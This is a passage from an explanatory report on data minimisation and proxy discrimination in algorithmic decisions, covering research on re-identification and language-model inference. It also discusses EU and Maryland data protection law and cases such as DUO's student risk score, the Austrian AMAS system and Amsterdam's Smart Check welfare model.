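The program deletes the cells with the lowest priority, and β sets how much weight privacy gets. To prevent re-identification, the researchers gave low scores to variables with many different values. Suppose the original program would keep phone numbers and delete sex. A phone number is nearly unique, so it scores 0, while sex scores 1. If β is 0.5, the phone number has a priority of 1 and sex has a priority of 0.5, so the program still deletes sex first. If β is 1.5, the priority of sex rises to 1.5 and the program deletes the phone number first. To prevent reconstruction, the researchers gave low scores to variables strongly correlated with the others.

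With β at 1.5, re-identification risk in the digit data fell by more than half for the same loss of accuracy, while reconstruction risk fell less. Raising β to 3 gave a worse balance between privacy and accuracy than 1.5, but a better one than ignoring privacy. The bank data showed similar improvements, but an employment dataset did not, possibly because the researchers had not found the right β for it.

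Ganesh and colleagues also warn that data minimisation tends to remove records that resemble the majority. People from minorities may therefore have more of their data left in the file and be more exposed if it leaks.

### How permitted variables stand in for a group

Reconstructing a sensitive variable takes deliberate effort, but a model can use a proxy without anyone intending it. A proxy is a permitted variable that carries information about a sensitive one, as education did in the earlier salary example.

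A single variable can be a proxy, as part-time work was for sex in a Spanish pension rule. The EU's Court of Justice found that the rule indirectly discriminated against women, who made up more than 80% of part-time workers. Other variables are proxies only in combination. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) gives a toy example of a bank whose model uses two variables that predict default only because together they identify divorced people. A realistic pair would be living alone and having once had a joint mortgage. Many people who live alone have never married, and many people with a joint mortgage are still married, but someone who lives alone and used to have a joint mortgage is much more likely to be divorced.

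The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used proxies without knowing students' ethnicity. From 2012 to 2023, it gave students a risk score to help decide whom to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The score used only type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents scored higher. When journalists raised concerns, a spokesman replied, "We don't know what a student's background is" (DutchNews.nl, 2023).

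*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines scores from 2014. The researchers used a program that repeatedly splits students into groups that differ in how often DUO labelled them high risk. The program did not use ethnicity either. They then used totals from the national statistics office to estimate how many students in each group had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe.

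| Group | Students | Labelled high risk | Non-European migration background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| More students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

A proxy can put one group at a disadvantage while also affecting many people outside it. If background made no further difference within each group, the figures above imply that DUO labelled about 28% of students with a non-European background high risk, compared with 18% of other students, and that nearly three-quarters of the students labelled high risk had a Dutch or European background.

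These figures don't show whether the score was accurate, because DUO had checked the actual living situation of only 3,179 students in the data. But PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reports that DUO had never evaluated the algorithm and had given some students higher scores without proper justification. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

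### Testing for proxies

An organisation could also look for proxies and remove them. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test that checks one variable at a time. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart but writes in a personal capacity. The test divides a variable's values into ranges and flags the variable if members of a group make up too large a share of any range. This can reveal, for example, that only one group ever gives a certain answer, which an average correlation might miss.

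The threshold has to depend on the size of the group, because a range in which 40% of people belong to a group means little if the group is half the population, but a lot if it is 3%. Sharma sets a required strength of evidence, *B*, which is how many times more common the range must be among members than among non-members. If members make up a share *π* of everyone, the threshold is:

*threshold = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ)*

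With *B* at 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%.

Sharma leaves the choice of *B* to the organisation, and with a high value the test could miss a case like DUO's, where students with a non-European background were only about three times as likely as others to be in the highest-scoring group. The test also examines one variable at a time, whereas DUO combined three. Like other bias tests, it requires data or estimates about who belongs to the group.

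Removing every proxy can make a model much less accurate, so Sharma suggests adjusting some of them instead. A 45-year credit history reveals that an applicant is probably over 60. If the lender records everything above 15 years as 15, it still learns whether someone has a long history but much less about their age. Sharma's method trains a program to make such adjustments. In tests, the adjusted variables revealed less about group membership than the originals did, and using them gave more accurate predictions than leaving them out. Several adjusted variables together could still reveal the group.

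Leaving out a sensitive variable can be enough if the remaining variables are only weak proxies for it. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) found that leaving out protected characteristics worked better than methods designed to make a model fair. But it used synthetic loan data, and it cautions that real data may contain stronger proxies.

### CVs, letters and case notes

An organisation can check each variable on a form, but a CV or a caseworker's note has no fixed list of variables. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now read such documents in bulk and combine small clues from them. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes research in which language models inferred people's location, age, income and sex from ordinary text.

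Tan, Khoo and colleagues (*Small Changes, Big Impact*, 2026) tested whether leaving names off CVs hides ethnicity and gender. They generated 100 CVs for real job advertisements in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, which differed only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed at the end. These details suggested that the applicant was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman.

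The researchers asked 18 language models to identify the applicants' ethnicity and gender. The models' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. Human volunteers did about as well, so a recruiter could also have guessed both.

One model, Gemini 3 Flash, identified ethnicity almost perfectly from languages alone. It needed several clues to identify gender, scoring 0.47 from languages alone, 0.77 once it also saw activities, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. An employer might reasonably remove languages from the CV if the job doesn't require them, but volunteering at a mosque would still be a clue to ethnicity.

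The models also chose some groups' CVs more often than others. Each model compared every version with a CV that lacked the extra details. On average, the most successful group's share of wins was 6.5 percentage points higher than the least successful group's. CVs suggesting Chinese men usually ranked highest, while those suggesting Indian and Malay applicants tended to rank lowest. Asking the models to explain their choices widened the average gap slightly, to 7.2 points.

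Tan and colleagues deliberately used stereotypes, so the results show how models can react to strong clues but don't measure how often they discriminate in practice. A robotics club may also suggest a useful skill. But in a smaller test where only the languages differed, all four models chose the Chinese-associated version most often, although none of the jobs required a particular language.

Removing names may not keep people anonymous either. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a language model internet access and text that people had written under pseudonyms. It identified many of them with few mistakes, matching what a human investigator would take hours to do. Case notes carry a similar risk. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) notes that a patient's job, location, family relationships and medical history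 can reveal sensitive facts even after a hospital has removed the obvious identifiers. Automatic removal of identifiers also works less well for some demographic groups.

### Sending a language model less

A welfare office that uses a language model to summarise letters could first delete personal details from them. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how many such details a model needs. Their program marked the names, places, dates and similar details in a message, and could keep each one, make it vaguer (such as "a city in the U.S." for New York) or delete it. It started with the most heavily edited version and restored details until the model's answer was as good as its answer to the full message.

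For everyday requests, OpenAI's GPT-5 did as well with 85.7% of the personal details deleted and 8.6% made vaguer, so only 5.7% had to stay unchanged. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, needed 69.7% of the details unchanged. More capable models can therefore work with less personal data, though they may also be better at inferring what is missing.

The researchers had two other language models try to recover the details. In one set of real conversations, the first guess at a person's name was right 90.3% of the time before the editing and never afterwards. Accuracy fell from 89.8% to 2.2% for locations and from 85.4% to 8.0% for occupations. Deleting a detail protected it better than making it vaguer.

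This seems to contradict the CV study, but the attackers had a harder task. They had to recover exact words, such as an employer's name, whereas Tan and colleagues' models only had to choose among four ethnic groups. Deleting names and places may therefore hide a letter writer's identity from a casual reader without hiding traits such as ethnicity.

Finding the minimum is also difficult in practice. The program needs the model's answer to the full message for comparison, so it can't protect that message from the company that runs the model. When Zhou and colleagues asked language models to choose the deletions, the models usually left in more information than necessary. Zhou and colleagues also cite research in which users underestimated what models could infer and often tried to hide information by paraphrasing, which did not work well.

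### What leaving a variable out still prevents

Leaving out a sensitive variable gives people some protection even if it can be inferred from other data. In the example of the 1,000 borrowers, a thief who stole the original answers would know about all 100 separations. A thief who had to infer them would miss 30 and be wrong about ten other people. A guess is also less useful to a blackmailer than a signed form. Omission protects people most when the fact is hard to infer from other data. A lender would struggle to infer from someone's income and missed payments that they grew up in foster care, but could often guess their age.

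Leaving out a sensitive variable also limits the harm from re-identification. An ex-partner may still find someone's record in a leaked file, but the record will not contain the answer about separation. Ganesh and colleagues' re-identification score does not reflect this benefit, because it measures only whether the attacker finds the right record, not how much the record reveals.

Not recording a fact also makes later reuse harder, for a similar reason. Rotterdam could put caseworkers' opinions into its fraud model because it had already stored them. An organisation that never recorded a fact can try to infer it, but it first needs data about people for whom the fact is known. It also has to decide to make the inference, and that decision is harder to present as routine use of existing records.

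Leaving out a variable also stops a model or employee from using the recorded answer directly. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) acknowledges that omission reduces explicit bias, but not discrimination through proxies. The reduction in explicit bias is lost if people guess the missing answer, as some employers apparently did after ban-the-box laws.

Omitting a sensitive variable gives little protection against unequal treatment through proxies, and it can make that treatment harder to notice. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), investigators had to rely on surnames and estimates until the statistics office supplied figures on DUO's students. By then the score had been in use for more than a decade. A lender that drops the question about separation has no answers to leak, but it can't promise that its model will treat separated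 people like everyone else unless it tests for this.

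## What the law counts as necessary data

Suppose the lender's tests show that the question about separation prevents 60 wrong refusals among 10,000 applicants, and that nobody could easily infer the answer from the rest of the form, so the question is both useful and intrusive. The GDPR allows the lender to ask it only if the answer is necessary, but does not settle whether better predictions are enough to make it necessary. The regulation also uses "necessary" in several places, so the lender may have to show necessity more than once.

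### The questions a controller has to answer

| Question for the controller | GDPR article | The lender's question about separation |
|---|---|---|
| What specific purpose do the data serve? | 5(1)(b) | Assessing whether the applicant can repay this loan |
| Which legal basis allows the processing? | 6 | Preparing a contract, a legal duty to check ability to repay, or the lender's legitimate interests |
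| Does the purpose require this fact about this person? | 5(1)(c) | Perhaps for applicants who have missed payments, hardly for the others |
| Do the data belong to a special category? | 9 | Not usually, but naming the former partner could reveal sexual orientation |
| Does a computer make the decision alone? | 22 | Yes, if the score alone leads to a refusal |
| Does the system's design keep the data to a minimum? | 25 | The form can hide the question from people who don't need to answer it |

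Apart from consent, every legal basis in Article 6 requires the processing to be necessary for something, such as a contract or a legal duty. Special categories of data, such as health data, also need an exception under Article 9. The exceptions include explicit consent and laws that serve a substantial public interest, but not legitimate interests or more accurate predictions. A lender therefore can't justify using a diagnosis just by showing that it makes its credit scores more accurate.

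Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects, as a loan refusal does. To automate such a decision, a lender needs the applicant's explicit consent, a law that authorises it, or proof that automation is necessary for the contract. The conditions are stricter if the decision uses special categories of data.

Article 25 applies from the moment the lender chooses how to process the data. By default, the lender may process only the data that each purpose requires. This limits how much data it collects, how long it stores them and who can see them.

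### A purpose that makes everything necessary

Whether data is necessary depends on the purpose it is used for, and a lender defines that purpose itself. In an invented example, a lender adds variables to its model one at a time.

| Variables in the model | Wrong refusals among 10,000 applicants |
|---|---|
| Income and missed payments | 640 |
| The same, plus rent | 600 |
| The same, plus recent separation | 540 |
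| The same, plus number of holidays last year | 538 |

If the purpose is to predict default as well as possible, the lender needs all five variables, including the holidays, because each one prevents some errors. The lender needs only the first three if the purpose is to keep wrong refusals to 6% of applicants. With a target of 5.5%, it would also need separation, but not the holidays. The lender could run these tests first and then choose a target that justifies the variables it already wanted.

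A purpose of doing something "as well as possible" allows no loss of accuracy. In the recommendation experiments described earlier, that standard made nearly all the data necessary. A company with such a purpose would comply with data minimisation while giving up almost none of its data.

Since a skilled lawyer can usually satisfy the rule against vague purposes, courts have to limit this through their interpretation of necessity.

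### A train ticket does not require a title

The French railway company SNCF Connect required customers buying tickets online to state whether they were "Monsieur" or "Madame". An association called Mousse complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, which rejected the complaint in 2021. Mousse appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which referred the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice.

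Data minimisation expresses the principle of proportionality, according to *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on its judgment of 9 January 2025 (case C-394/23). A company that relies on its contract with a customer to justify processing data must show that the processing is "objectively indispensable" to performing that contract properly. SNCF did not need its customers' titles because it could greet them with a neutral phrase.

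According to Van Quathem and Bertrand (2025), in *CJEU finds customers’ title is not necessary data*, the Court accepted that a rail contract includes some communication, such as sending the ticket and announcing changes to the journey. But the company had described its purpose as communication personalised by title, which made the title necessary by definition. The Court instead considered what communicating with a passenger requires. Similarly, a lender could not avoid the test by describing its purpose as "scoring applicants by family situation".

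SNCF also argued that it used gender to offer single-sex carriages on night trains and to assist disabled passengers. The Court replied that these services did not justify collecting every customer's title.

The company's other possible legal basis was legitimate interests, which requires that the interest be legitimate, that the processing be necessary for it, and that the customer's rights not outweigh it. The Court left the final assessment to the Conseil d'État but indicated that collecting customers' titles would probably not meet these conditions. Common practice does not make data necessary, customers would not expect a railway to process their gender identity, and there was a risk of discrimination. Customers' right to object later could not make the processing lawful if it had no valid basis.

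### Applying the ruling to a variable that works

Van Quathem and Bertrand report that processing is not necessary if the organisation could reasonably achieve its objective "just as effectively" by less intrusive means. SNCF lost nothing by dropping the title, because a neutral greeting works as well as a gendered one, but a lender that drops a predictive variable makes more errors. The table applies this test to four versions of the lender's form, again with invented figures.

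| What the form asks | People asked | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause of missed payments | 0 | 600 |
| Whether a one-off event, now over, caused the missed payments | 2,000 | 550 |
| Whether a separation caused the missed payments | 2,000 | 540 |
| Whether the applicant has recently separated, asked of everyone | 10,000 | 540 |

The ruling clearly excludes the last version, because the lender gets the same result by asking only the 2,000 people with missed payments. SNCF could likewise ask only the passengers who wanted a single-sex carriage.

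The choice between the two questions is harder when people have missed payments. The general question reveals less but leads to ten more wrong refusals, so it is not literally "just as effective". If courts read those words strictly, almost any measurable gain in accuracy will justify collecting more revealing data, and the problem of the broad purpose will return.

Proportionality can still rule out the more specific question, because even a useful question can be too intrusive for what it achieves. At the earlier figure of €2,000 for each wrong refusal, the more specific question is worth €20,000, or €10 for each of the 2,000 people asked. If the harm to the average applicant from naming the separation is valued at more than €10, the general question is the better choice. The Court didn't propose a calculation like this, and had no reason to, since accuracy was not at issue in *Mousse*.

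Whether data counts as necessary also depends on the legal basis. A lender can pay out a loan and collect the instalments without knowing that an applicant has separated, so it would be hard to show that this information is objectively indispensable to the contract. The lender could reply that a credit check is an integral part of lending, but it would still have to explain why the check doesn't work without this information. It would have a better case under legitimate interests if it told applicants about that interest when it asked. Applicants expect questions about their income, but perhaps not about their relationships. The lender could not justify the question by showing that its competitors ask it too.

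### Unlimited data for better advertising

The Court considered data with more obvious predictive value in *Schrems v Meta* (case C-446/21), which it decided on 4 October 2024. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had received advertisements on Facebook that seemed to target gay men, although he had not stated his sexual orientation on his profile. Meta, which owns Facebook, also collected data about users' visits to other websites and apps.

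The Court held that data minimisation prevents a social network from combining and analysing, for targeted advertising, all the personal data it has obtained, without a time limit or any distinction between types of data. Data about someone's visits to other sites presumably help Meta predict which advertisements they will click on, but that did not entitle it to use all the data it could obtain.

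The GDPR lifts its ban on processing special categories of data if a person has clearly made the data public. Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation during a public panel discussion, but the Court ruled that this did not allow Meta to use other data about his orientation, obtained from outside its platform, to personalise advertisements. Disclosing a sensitive fact therefore does not give an organisation permission to gather more data about it.

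The ruling is a strong argument against a company collecting everything and keeping it indefinitely. It gives less guidance on a single question on a loan form, because the Court did not set a maximum storage period or say which types of data Meta could use. A better loan decision may also matter more than a better advertisement, since a wrong refusal can cost an applicant €2,000, while an irrelevant advertisement does the viewer little harm.

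### Accurate data and accurate predictions

Article 5 of the GDPR also contains a principle of accuracy, which concerns whether personal data are correct and up to date. The ICO's guidance on AI distinguishes this from "statistical accuracy", which is how often a model's predictions are right. An organisation doesn't have to achieve perfect statistical accuracy to comply with the principle, which weakens any argument that the GDPR requires a lender to collect more data to improve its predictions. The organisation should not, however, present a prediction about someone as an established fact.

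The principle of fairness gives the lender a better argument. The ICO considers that a system that draws conclusions about people must be accurate enough for its purpose, or using it may be unfair. Under the preamble to the GDPR, organisations that profile people should likewise use suitable statistical methods and minimise the risk of errors. Like the adequacy requirement, these expectations can count against basing decisions on too little data.

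The ICO advises organisations to identify the trade-off between accuracy and minimisation when designing a system, look for technical ways to reduce it, and record why they chose the balance they did. The ban on collecting facts just in case still applies, so a variable's later predictive value does not justify having collected it. A developer can still run a pilot like the one with 2,000 volunteers, but before it begins they need a reason for testing each variable.

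The European Data Protection Board took a similar approach in its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. It expects regulators to check whether a developer could achieve the same purpose with less personal data or none, and whether the amount used is proportionate to that purpose. Neither regulator gives a figure for how much accuracy an organisation must give up. The ICO's advice is most useful as a check on the lender's honesty, because a lender that writes down its target before the tests can't choose it afterwards.

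### The Austrian jobseeker algorithm

The dispute over the Austrian public employment service, the AMS, concerned a model that used health data and several other sensitive variables. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the AMS began developing the system in 2016 and piloted it from the end of 2018. The system, called AMAS, used these variables:

- age group, gender and country group
- education, occupational group and career history
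- health impairment and care responsibilities
- length of unemployment and the state of the regional labour market

AMAS estimated each person's chance of finding work and placed them in a group with high, medium or low prospects. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco explain in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* that the AMS wanted to focus on the middle group, where help might make the most difference. People in the low group could still use 90–95% of the support measures, but not expensive specialised training.

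Health impairment belongs to the special categories in Article 9. Gender and care responsibilities do not, although using them can lead to discrimination. Country group may be a proxy for ethnic origin.

In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the system from 1 January 2021, when the AMS had planned to make its use mandatory. The authority found that no law explicitly authorised the AMS to profile jobseekers, and that the results could influence advisers so strongly that the computer was in effect making the decision. Only non-binding internal guidelines governed how advisers used the results.

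The AMS appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban in December 2020. The court found that the AMS's statutory task of placing people in suitable jobs gave it a legal basis, and that the public interest in this task also justified using the health data. It also held that Article 22 did not apply because AMAS only informed the advisers, who made the final decision.

The data protection authority then took the case to Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, which waited for a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that receives the score relies heavily on it. A bank usually refuses an applicant whose score is too low, so the agency has already made the important decision.

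Two weeks later, on 21 December, the Austrian court overturned the 2020 judgment and sent the case back. It agreed that the AMS had a legal basis for processing both the ordinary and the sensitive data. But it held that an AMAS result could count as an automated decision even though an adviser assigned the person to a group. Telling advisers not to accept the result unquestioningly did not prove that they used their own judgement. If the results were decisive, the AMS would need a law that authorised automated decisions, and it had none.

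On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. It found that advisers' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature", PPC Land reports. Advisers interviewed each jobseeker before assessing them. They could correct the computer's result, and the system could not reverse the correction. They could also read an explanation of each classification and request a plausibility check. The AMS monitored how often advisers made corrections, so it could intervene if an office routinely accepted the computer's results.

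These arrangements are stronger evidence than instructions alone, but they mostly show what advisers were allowed to do. The campaigners' complaints about short sessions and pressure on counsellors suggest that practice may have differed. Figures on how often advisers changed a result, and in which direction, would be better evidence of what they did. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court did not allow another ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

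### What the Austrian courts decided about the variables

The courts approved processing sensitive data for a task that the law describes in general terms as placing people efficiently in jobs that suit them and helping them overcome obstacles. An adviser could hardly find suitable work for someone without knowing whether they are ill or have a child to care for.

This does not show that the model needed these facts to sort people into three groups. According to Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, the main issues before the Supreme Administrative Court were whether the AMS was acting as a public authority, whether it had a legal basis, and whether the system made automated decisions. To test whether the model needed gender, for instance, the AMS could have retrained it without that variable and measured how many people it then placed in the wrong group.

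If such a test had shown that gender raised the share of correct classifications from 80% to 80.3%, a court would have had to decide whether that gain justified placing some women in a lower group because employers had hired fewer women in the past. The rulings do not address that kind of balancing.

The 2025 judgment is relevant to whether the data were adequate. AMAS recorded education at only three levels and ignored motivation, housing and debts. The AMS trained advisers to consider these facts themselves. This kept some private information out of the model, and a jobseeker could mention a debt in an interview without it automatically lowering their score. But advisers may have weighed such facts inconsistently, and an outsider can test a model for bias more easily than thousands of separate conversations.

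### Pending changes to the GDPR

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, could change several of these steps. A new Article 88c would have allowed organisations to develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interests. The Commission also proposed a new exception to Article 9's ban on processing special categories of data, according to a summary by the Council of the EU. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, has to agree on the final text with the European Parliament.

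The Council at first resisted. In comments collected by the Council of the EU, Latvia objected that an exception for one technology would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality. Two lenders could ask the same questions but face different rules because one used an AI system and the other a simple formula. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reports that the governments opposed Article 88c in April 2026. A draft of 21 May also left out the legitimate-interest basis, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

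The position that the Council agreed on 21 October 2026 (document ST 14756/2026) restores the idea as Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes the main changes:

- **Legal basis:** An organisation may process personal data to develop or operate an AI system on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Safeguards and the right to object apply whatever legal basis it uses.
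- **Special categories:** Sensitive data may remain in training data only if they are there incidentally, not because the organisation deliberately collected them. An organisation that finds such data must delete them. If it can't, it must keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.
- **Pseudonymised data:** Records with names replaced by codes do not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people. They become personal data again if the recipient passes them to someone who can.

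The exception for sensitive data might cover a lender whose training data include a customer's letter that happens to mention depression. It would not cover a lender that asks about depression, because the lender would be collecting that information deliberately. An organisation that deliberately collects ethnicity data to test for bias would still need another exemption, such as Article 4a of the AI Act.

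The rule on pseudonymised data could have a larger effect on data minimisation. If loan records are not personal data in the hands of a software developer, the GDPR does not require the developer to minimise them. Borrowers' protection then depends on the developer being unable to identify them, and in the experiments in the previous section, people could be easy to single out even after most of their data had been removed. A contractor that processes the records on the lender's behalf would still be bound by the GDPR.

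Critics disagree with Cornelißen about how much Article 88bis would permit. *AI* (2026), by the privacy organisation noyb, describes the article as a general permission for companies to use personal data "in the context of AI", including old social media posts and data about people who have never been their customers. noyb's founder, Schrems, calls this a "digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb adds that the safeguards in the text mostly repeat existing duties.

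Cornelißen reads the article more narrowly. Companies already often rely on legitimate interests to train AI, though the law on this is disputed. They would still have to weigh those interests against people's rights. On this reading, the lender would also still have to show that it needs each variable, because the legitimate interests basis covers only necessary processing and Article 5 applies separately. noyb is right that the listed safeguards add little, but the claim that companies could do "basically anything" holds only if courts treat the new article as deciding the balance in advance, which a clearer text could rule out.

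Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI rules. Both may be right, since Germany mainly criticised other parts of the package, such as the protection of trade secrets.

The Commission also proposed to change when an automated decision counts as necessary for a contract. At present, an organisation may struggle to show necessity if a human could decide equally well. Under the proposal, automation could count as necessary even then. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study that applied the change to a dispute over Uber drivers' accounts. Uber's systems had flagged four drivers for suspected fraud, and a Dutch court found that the company had not shown meaningful human involvement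 in three of the cases. The researchers argue that the change would have let Uber claim that it needed automated fraud detection anyway.

This change may not be adopted. The Council's first draft appeared to drop it, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. A joint draft report from two parliamentary committees largely keeps the existing safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

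None of these amendments is law yet. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reports that the political groups in Parliament were still far apart in early October. Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November, and Rudl expects it to adopt its position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can begin only after that, so any of the wording may still change.

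### Maryland's stricter rule

The Online Data Privacy Act in the US state of Maryland took effect on 1 October 2025. Under the act, a company may collect or use sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or religion, only if this is "strictly necessary" to provide or maintain a specific product or service that the consumer has requested. Consent does not remove this requirement. The act also bans the sale of sensitive data.

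Maryland ties necessity to what the consumer asked for, whereas the GDPR ties it to the organisation's stated purpose. Suppose a customer asks a meal-planning app for recipes suitable for people with diabetes. The app needs to know about the diabetes to provide them. Maryland's law does not allow it to use the diagnosis to predict which customers will cancel their subscriptions, however accurate the prediction, because no customer requested that.

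Maryland's law is less clear when extra data would improve the service the customer requested. The app could suggest recipes without knowing about the customer's kidney disease, but it could suggest somewhat better ones if it knew. The law does not define "strictly necessary", so a court would have to decide whether the customer asked for suitable recipes or for the best ones the app could produce. The law also exempts state agencies and many financial institutions, so it would not apply to a benefits office and often would not apply to a lender.

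## Consulting the people affected and disclosing the variables

The law does not specify how much accuracy justifies an intrusive question. Usually the organisation that wants the data decides, and applicants find out when they see the form, if at all. The organisation could instead consult applicants before it collects anything, and publish the variables it chooses. Amsterdam tried part of this with Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate.

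### How Smart Check worked

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. At the time, caseworkers reviewed every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could request bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

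The model used 15 variables, including whether someone had received benefits before, the value of their assets and how many addresses they had on file. It did not use gender, nationality or ethnicity, and its designers also tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how each variable affects a score. Applicants who scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

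Like Rotterdam, Amsterdam trained its model on about 3,400 people whom staff had already chosen to investigate. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of these cases had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

### The Participation Council's advice

In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. Staff explained the model's purpose, its data and the bias analysis so far, according to openresearch.amsterdam, a site about the city's research. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop.

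The council considered it discriminatory to treat variables such as year of birth as signs of fraud. It also found the use of personal data disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the city would score about 33 applicants for each fraudulent application. The council was also concerned that the city used algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

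Caseworkers already read every application, so the objection about scale applies more to profiling every applicant than to collecting their data. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city reduced the number of variables, removing age and others that might introduce bias, and continued the project.

### A bias that changed direction

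In May 2022 the city ran the model on recent applications. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Because of proxies, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

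The city measured bias by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much the measured bias depends on the metric.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
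| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in these data warranted investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When groups differ in this way, reducing the gap on one measure can widen it on another. The city chose its measure to spread needless investigations evenly across groups.

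To correct the bias, the city changed the weight of each training record. Among applications that warranted investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. For the other applications, it did the opposite. This weakened the association between a non-Western nationality and the label "investigation worthy". The correction was a form of audit-only use of nationality data.

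After the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide discrimination against groups such as migrant women.

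In 2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Both differences were the reverse of those in the first test.

Chance might explain part of this. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. It would then have wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women. With 800 people in each group, the margin of error on that 2.2-percentage-point gap is about three points. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative difference would be just large enough that chance would be unlikely to explain it. A pilot of this size could therefore leave the city unsure whether its model discriminated.

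### Two accounts of the pilot

Accounts differ on whether the model worked better than caseworkers. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations and barely changed the chance of finding an application that warranted one.

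According to Lighthouse Reports, the city ran the journalists' tests on its own records and returned totals for eight demographic groupings, which the journalists used to calculate several error rates. They still had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. For a fair comparison with the model, caseworkers would have had to screen the same applications independently. The Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed them at the same time, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot.

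Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants, because a much smaller share of them warranted investigation than of the people in the training data. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but would not necessarily have removed the bias.

In November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that the city had not shown enough need for the model to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The elected city council agreed in April 2024. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

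### Whether "do not build it" was an available answer

The Participation Council changed the model's variables but not the decision to build it. When the council objected to year of birth, the developer could delete that variable and continue. Deleting variables could not resolve the council's objection to profiling all applicants in order to find a few, because profiling them was the purpose of the model.

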